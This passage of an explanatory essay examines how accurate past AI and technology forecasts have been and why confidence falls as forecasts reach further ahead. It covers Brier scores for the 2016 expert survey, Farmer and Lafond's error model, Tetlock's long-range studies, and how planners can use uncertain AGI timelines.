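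Even if forecasters did always answer "20 years", that would not prove them irrational. Someone who thinks AGI depends on a breakthrough with a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should give a median of 20 years whenever they are asked, whether in 1970 or 2010. Treating that median as a deadline would be a mistake, because the same view implies a 25% chance that the breakthrough takes more than 40 years.

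### The 2016 survey's milestones

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is a better test, because everyone answered fixed questions and nobody could pick out memorable forecasts afterwards. Levermore (2023) scored the survey's 32 milestones in February 2023. The table gives the years by which the median respondent saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. These can differ from the survey's headline dates, because Grace and colleagues also used answers from people who were asked for probabilities instead of years. The headline date for school essays, for example, was 2026.

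| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2019; arguable, since the program beat professionals outside the tournament |
| Win at StarCraft | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Arguable; DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | Not yet |
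| Translate as well as bilingual people | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | After February 2023; exact date arguable |
| Write a school essay that earns high marks | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | Probably 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | By February 2023 |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | By 2026, judging by the harder problems AI has solved |
| Come up with and prove top theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | Proofs by 2026; choosing the theorems is arguable |

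Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 had come true by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He measured accuracy with the Brier score,

*B* = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*pₙ* − *oₙ*)²) / *n*

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

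This is good evidence that the researchers judged the overall pace well, but weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones were reached, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. But choosing 31% would have required hindsight, and Levermore slightly worsened the researchers' score by rounding their probabilities down.

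Some of the verdicts are debatable. Respondents estimated when a leading laboratory *could* reach a milestone within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could check only what laboratories had publicly done. A program that wins at Angry Birds may have been feasible for years without anyone bothering to build it. According to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, the forum version of his review, he changed his mind about StarCraft and one other milestone within two days, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

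A review in 2023 also could not detect forecasts that were much too late. The median respondent had given AI only a 10% chance of reaching the required level in the Putnam competition by 2031, and so a chance below 10% by 2023. That looked like good judgment in 2023, but AI then reached that level before 2031. The researchers expected AI to manage laundry too early, giving it a 90% chance by 2026.

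Forecasts about mathematics have been both too early and too late. Simon expected a computer to produce an important theorem by 1967, about three decades too early, while researchers in 2016 expected top-level theorems around 2066, perhaps 40 years too late. Forecasts about household robots have mostly been too early. John McCarthy's 1978 estimate that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away could still prove correct, but the range was too wide to be useful for planning.

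### Moravec, Kurzweil and the credit for a correct trend

Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the cost of computing. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both milestones came early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could do as many simple calculations a second.

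But no human-level AI ran on those cards. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but his estimate of the brain's computing power is still disputed, and Cotra's central estimate in 2020 was a hundred times higher. A human-level AI also needs software, and training it takes much more computing than running it.

Ray Kurzweil extended similar trends and has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, his date for human-level AI. Most AI researchers at the time would have thought this far too early. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some company leaders expect AGI before 2029. Kurzweil's prediction is still unresolved, and the result may depend on the rules of the test, since language models already pass some versions.

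Armstrong and Sotala explain why his reasoning is disputed. They distinguish progress by "grind", which comes from steady work and money, from progress by "insight", which needs new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, as the long decline in computer chip prices shows, but they are bad at predicting insight. A forecast based on computing power therefore works only if AI needs no unpredictable insight, and forecasters often leave this assumption out of their argument. The success of large neural networks has made the assumption more plausible than it was in 2012, but those networks also depend on inventions that could not have been predicted from chip prices.

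A correct date would deserve some credit anyway, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much. Suppose a reader gives Kurzweil's theory a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within three years of 2029, and if it is wrong, the chance is 15%. Should AGI arrive in that period, the probability that the theory is right rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15) ≈ 45%

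The reader should then take the theory much more seriously but still think it slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The number of other people who had named a similar date would also matter. The median of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions was 2030, so if AGI arrives around then, many forecasters with quite different theories will have been about as accurate as Kurzweil.

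## Why does confidence fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

Long-range forecasts of AI have missed by decades in both directions, while one-year forecasts of test scores have come much closer. People usually trust a forecast less the further ahead it reaches, and they have several reasons to. Some are arithmetical and apply to any technology, while others concern how people make forecasts and respond to them.

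### A small error in the rate becomes a large one

Suppose two forecasters agree on AI's current task horizon, but one thinks it doubles every four months and the other every seven. After *t* months, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7), which is about 2.4 after one year and about 86 after five.

| Time ahead | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Ratio |
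|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold | 5.9 |
| 5 years | 33,000-fold | 380-fold | 86 |
| 10 years | 1.1 billion-fold | 145,000-fold | 7,400 |

The disagreement looks much smaller when expressed in dates. Ten doublings, which make the horizon about a thousand times longer, take 40 months at the faster rate and 70 at the slower one. Counting from December 2026, they end in April 2030 or October 2032. Two people can therefore disagree 86-fold about how long the horizon will be in five years, but by only two and a half years about when those ten doublings will be complete.

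The gap between the forecasters' dates still grows as they look further ahead. Twenty doublings take 80 months at four months each and 140 months at seven, a difference of five years. The forecasters may also disagree about how many doublings AI needs. Kokotajlo considered two horizons for an Automated Coder, one month and 100 years, which are about ten doublings apart.

### Shocks add up

Even a forecaster who knew the average rate exactly would make errors, because progress is uneven. A shortage or a new idea can push a technology off its trend, perhaps permanently. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how quickly the resulting errors should grow and checked the answer against the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer.

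In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by an average amount *μ* plus a random shock *n*:

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

Each year starts from wherever the last shock left the cost, so the shocks accumulate. The forecaster doesn't know *μ* and has to estimate it from the past *m* yearly changes. If the estimate is *μ̂*, the error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is

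error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + (the sum of *τ* shocks)

If each shock has variance *K*² and the shocks are independent, their sum has variance *τK*². An average of *m* past changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying it by *τ* multiplies the variance by *τ*². The total is

variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table applies this to a technology with 20 years of past data. The last column gives the typical error (one standard deviation) if *K* is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels.

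| Years ahead | Shocks (*τ*) | Wrong rate (*τ*²/20) | Total | Typical error in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1.8-fold |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2.6-fold |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 5.2-fold |

Shocks cause most of the error in short-range forecasts, but uncertainty about the true rate causes most of it once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), an increase of about 12% here.

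METR's task-horizon trend goes back only to 2019. With seven years of data instead of 20, the total for a ten-year forecast rises from 15 to about 24, and uncertainty about the rate contributes more than the shocks do in any forecast beyond seven years.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond took each possible date in the past and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for such runs fitted well. Solar panel prices had been falling by about 10% a year, and under this version there was a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

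The test was biased somewhat in favor of trend extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out.

Agreement between two forecasting methods may also add little confidence, because both can make the same error. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from how much of it people have produced so far, while a trend over time predicts it from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one of these two methods misses, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

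### Trends can break

The formula assumes that the average rate stays the same, but it can change permanently. AI progress could slow when developers can no longer multiply their spending, or speed up if AI takes over AI research. If the chance of such a change is 5% each year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is 1 − 0.95^*T*. That is 23% over five years, 40% over ten and 64% over 20.

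More data on the old trend will not reduce this risk. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their records, but not enough large ones to make the forecasts useless. That conclusion applies to a whole collection of technologies, and the trend for any one of them can still break sharply. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

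### A chain of steps

Some forecasts depend on a story instead of a trend, and every step in the story must happen for the forecast to come true. If the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, a five-step story has a 33% chance and a ten-step story has an 11% chance. The chances of the missing abilities that AGI may need multiply in the same way. Stories about the distant future usually need more steps, so they should be less likely. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* makes a similar argument and concludes that participants' long-range answers in a forecasting tournament "read more like opinion polls" than like predictions.

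Multiplying in this way is often a mistake, because the steps are related. The correct calculation uses the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*:

*P*(all steps) = *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × *P*(*A*₃ given *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

If AI has already automated coding, its training methods probably work well and its developers probably have plenty of money, and both make the next step more likely. If five successive steps have chances of 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all five happen is 55%.

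There may also be more than one route to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. A forecaster who divides one route into enough steps and ignores the others can make almost any event look improbable.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is therefore a good argument against a detailed story like *AI 2027*, in which specific events happen in specific months, but a much weaker one against the claim that superintelligence will arrive by some route in the next ten years.

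### Vague targets and slow feedback

A forecast for next year usually concerns something that already exists, such as a test or a company's revenue, while a distant forecast may concern something that nobody can yet describe properly. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples from old reports. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that could pass IQ tests and do nothing else would count. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to judge.

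Forecasts of AGI are more like the first example, and a change of definition can move the date by decades. Superintelligence is even harder to forecast because there is no existing case to compare it with. Even a precise forecast can become hard to check, because the organisation that measured the quantity may have stopped measuring it by the time the forecast comes due.

People also get little practice at judging the distant future. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone who makes ten-year forecasts may see only three or four rounds of results in a career. Feedback does help some forecasters of AI. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which people forecast AI's scores on tests. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning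 researchers had become better at judging their own uncertainty, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Nobody has had such feedback about AGI, since no forecast of its arrival has yet come true.

Debate doesn't seem to make up for the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent four months discussing long-term threats, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

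### People react to forecasts

Forecasts of AI can change what they predict, because the people who build, fund and regulate AI read them. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers, which can bring AGI sooner, and that pessimistic ones may do the opposite. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law began as his observation about how many transistors fit on a chip. The industry then built its plans around it, because each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the schedule.

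Vanston writes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true, because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. A successful warning may therefore look like a mistake in hindsight.

These reactions matter more in longer-range forecasts because people have more time to react. Companies have already bought many of the chips they will use next year, but AI in 2035 will depend on investments and laws that nobody has decided on yet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, which shows that a leading company will sometimes stop voluntarily. A pause of weeks makes almost no difference to a forecast for 2035, but a long halt agreed between governments could delay AGI by years. Lifland and colleagues avoided this problem in their forecasts for 2027 by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone forecasting 2035 can make the same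 assumption, but it is much less likely to hold for nine years than for one.

### Accuracy and distance in other fields

These reasons suggest that accuracy should fall with distance, but they don't show how fast. The best direct evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast political events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them. One set of questions asked which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and another asked which national borders would change. The table gives Brier scores averaged across all three distances. A score of 0 is perfect.

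| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Rise in the score per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders got worse as they reached further ahead, but the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well forecasters separated the events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead scored 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The subject of the forecast mattered more than its distance, since forecasts about borders only five years ahead scored 0.86.

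This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The results may not apply to AI in the 2020s, which is changing quickly in a more turbulent period.

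Research on technology forecasts gives similar results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and how far ahead it looked affected its accuracy. Shorter-range and quantitative forecasts were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the errors can't be corrected by moving every predicted date in the same direction.

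A second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), found that forecasts reaching more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those reaching ten, but it allowed longer forecasts larger errors. It analysed 423 forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, on subjects from energy to population, and generally counted a forecast as successful if its timing was wrong by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead. A ten-year forecast could therefore be three years out, and a 30-year forecast nine years out. If both succeed equally often under this rule, the error in years still grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches, as it does when forecasters disagree about a doubling time.

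Some quantities are much easier to forecast than others. Economists' models give fairly reliable ranges for average growth in output per person over the next ten years, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Interest rates are harder to forecast, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* finds that most models' ranges contained markedly fewer than the 68% of outcomes they were meant to. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examines forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 innovations they thought very likely to arrive before 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and accuracy varied widely between fields.

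As of 2019, Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, had found no large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead from which he could draw firm conclusions. Past forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. There is usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, and many had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check the results. Tetlock's later tournaments avoided most of these faults, but most of their questions were about events only one to six months away. *How feasible is long range forecasting* suggests that superforecasters' accuracy might fall "fairly slowly" beyond that range, but notes that this is only an extrapolation.

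### When the distant forecast is the surer one

Confidence can rise with distance when forecasters estimate the chance that something will have happened *by* a certain date, which is a very common kind of question. That chance can only rise as the date moves further away, so a forecaster can be surer about 2100 than about 2050. The LEAP panel's rough overall estimates of the chance of AGI show this.

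| AGI by | Chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 2050 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 2065 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 2100 | 80% | 0.16 |

The last column shows *p*(1 − *p*), the score a forecaster should expect if the probability *p* is right. The hardest dates to forecast are those near the median, where *p* is close to 50%. On these numbers, "yes, by 2100" is as likely to be right as "no, not by 2039".

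Forecasters may underestimate the chance that events will happen by distant dates. If the yearly risk stays the same, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more did not raise their forecasts enough for later dates, although nuclear experts came closest. If people make the same mistake about AGI, the chances they give for 2100 are too low compared with those they give for 2030. But the yearly chance of AGI is probably not constant, so this calculation is only a rough check.

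Distance in years is also a poor measure of how much will change. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, the ones that improved fastest were also the most erratic. By their basic formula, a typical error in forecasting the cost of computer memory one year ahead is nearly 50%, compared with only about 10% for the cost of milk in the United States 20 years ahead.

Confidence in a forecast depends on how well we understand its subject, as well as on how far ahead it reaches. A forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 concerns the near future, but no such system has ever existed and forecasters disagree about what it requires. A forecast of smartphone sales in 2035 reaches eight years further but is much less speculative, because analysts know how many people own phones and how often they replace them. If AGI is only a year or two away, even near-term forecasts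 of AI have to cover systems that we don't yet understand well.

### Uncertainty is no reason to wait

A forecaster who becomes less certain about when AGI will arrive has to spread the probability toward both earlier and later dates. This weakens the argument, which people sometimes make, that there is no hurry to prepare for AGI because nobody knows when it will arrive. Suppose the median is 20 years away and the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what happens as the curve gets wider.

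| About two-thirds of the probability lies between | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 30 years | 4% | 4% |
| 10 and 40 years | 16% | 16% |
| 7 and 60 years | 26% | 26% |

The least certain forecaster has the most reason to prepare for AGI arriving early. Suppose preparation costs a fixed amount now and prevents a loss only if AGI arrives within ten years. To justify that cost, the loss must be more than about 23 times as large under the forecast in the first row, but only about four times as large under the forecast in the last row.

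The same forecaster also has the most reason to worry about preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues list harms such as rules that small companies can't afford to follow, obstacles to open-source software, and money diverted from present problems. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Sarma and colleagues favour measures useful on any timeline, such as government staff who can test AI systems.

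A better argument for waiting is that evidence may soon reduce the uncertainty. That justifies delaying only the measures that a government can take quickly once the evidence arrives. Others, such as retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, take years to set up, so a government that waits until people lose their jobs will be too late to help many of them.

### How to use a distant forecast

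Forecasters can keep a distant forecast useful by deliberately making it less precise. The simplest way is to give a range. Kokotajlo's 10–90% range for AI that matches top experts, which ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, reflected his uncertainty better than a single year would have, but it was harder to plan around. Such a range is also hard to check, because testing whether a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the answer eight times out of ten requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and the arrival of AGI would provide only one.

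**Conditional forecasts** account for how people might react. Sarma and colleagues note that a 20% chance of some event does not tell a government whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast differs under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. Most of these forecasts can never be scored, because three yes-or-no conditions, for example, create eight possible futures and only one will happen.

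Intermediate milestones bring back some of the missing feedback. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of who does well. A milestone is useful for forecasting AGI only if reaching it would change the forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI reaches a certain milestone by 2028. If it does, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 70%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 30%. The forecast today is then

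0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

and by 2028 it will have moved 20 points one way or the other. If the two chances were 52% and 48%, the milestone would be just as easy to check but would reveal almost nothing about AGI. Forecasters gain precision about the milestone, but they have to guess how strongly it is linked to the thing they care about.

Planners can also work without settling on a single forecast. Military planners prepare for serious, plausible crises even when they can't agree on how likely those crises are. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating early AGI the same way, with scenarios and triggers for reviewing them. Their example triggers are an AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

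They advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and no single success led to a dramatic change in policy. A trigger is hard to define in advance, and people may still dispute whether AI has reached it. METR's three figures for the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could do ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. If a government had promised to act once AI could do a 40-hour task, two of those figures would have met the threshold and the third would not. A trigger can be this imprecise if it only requires officials to meet and review the evidence again.
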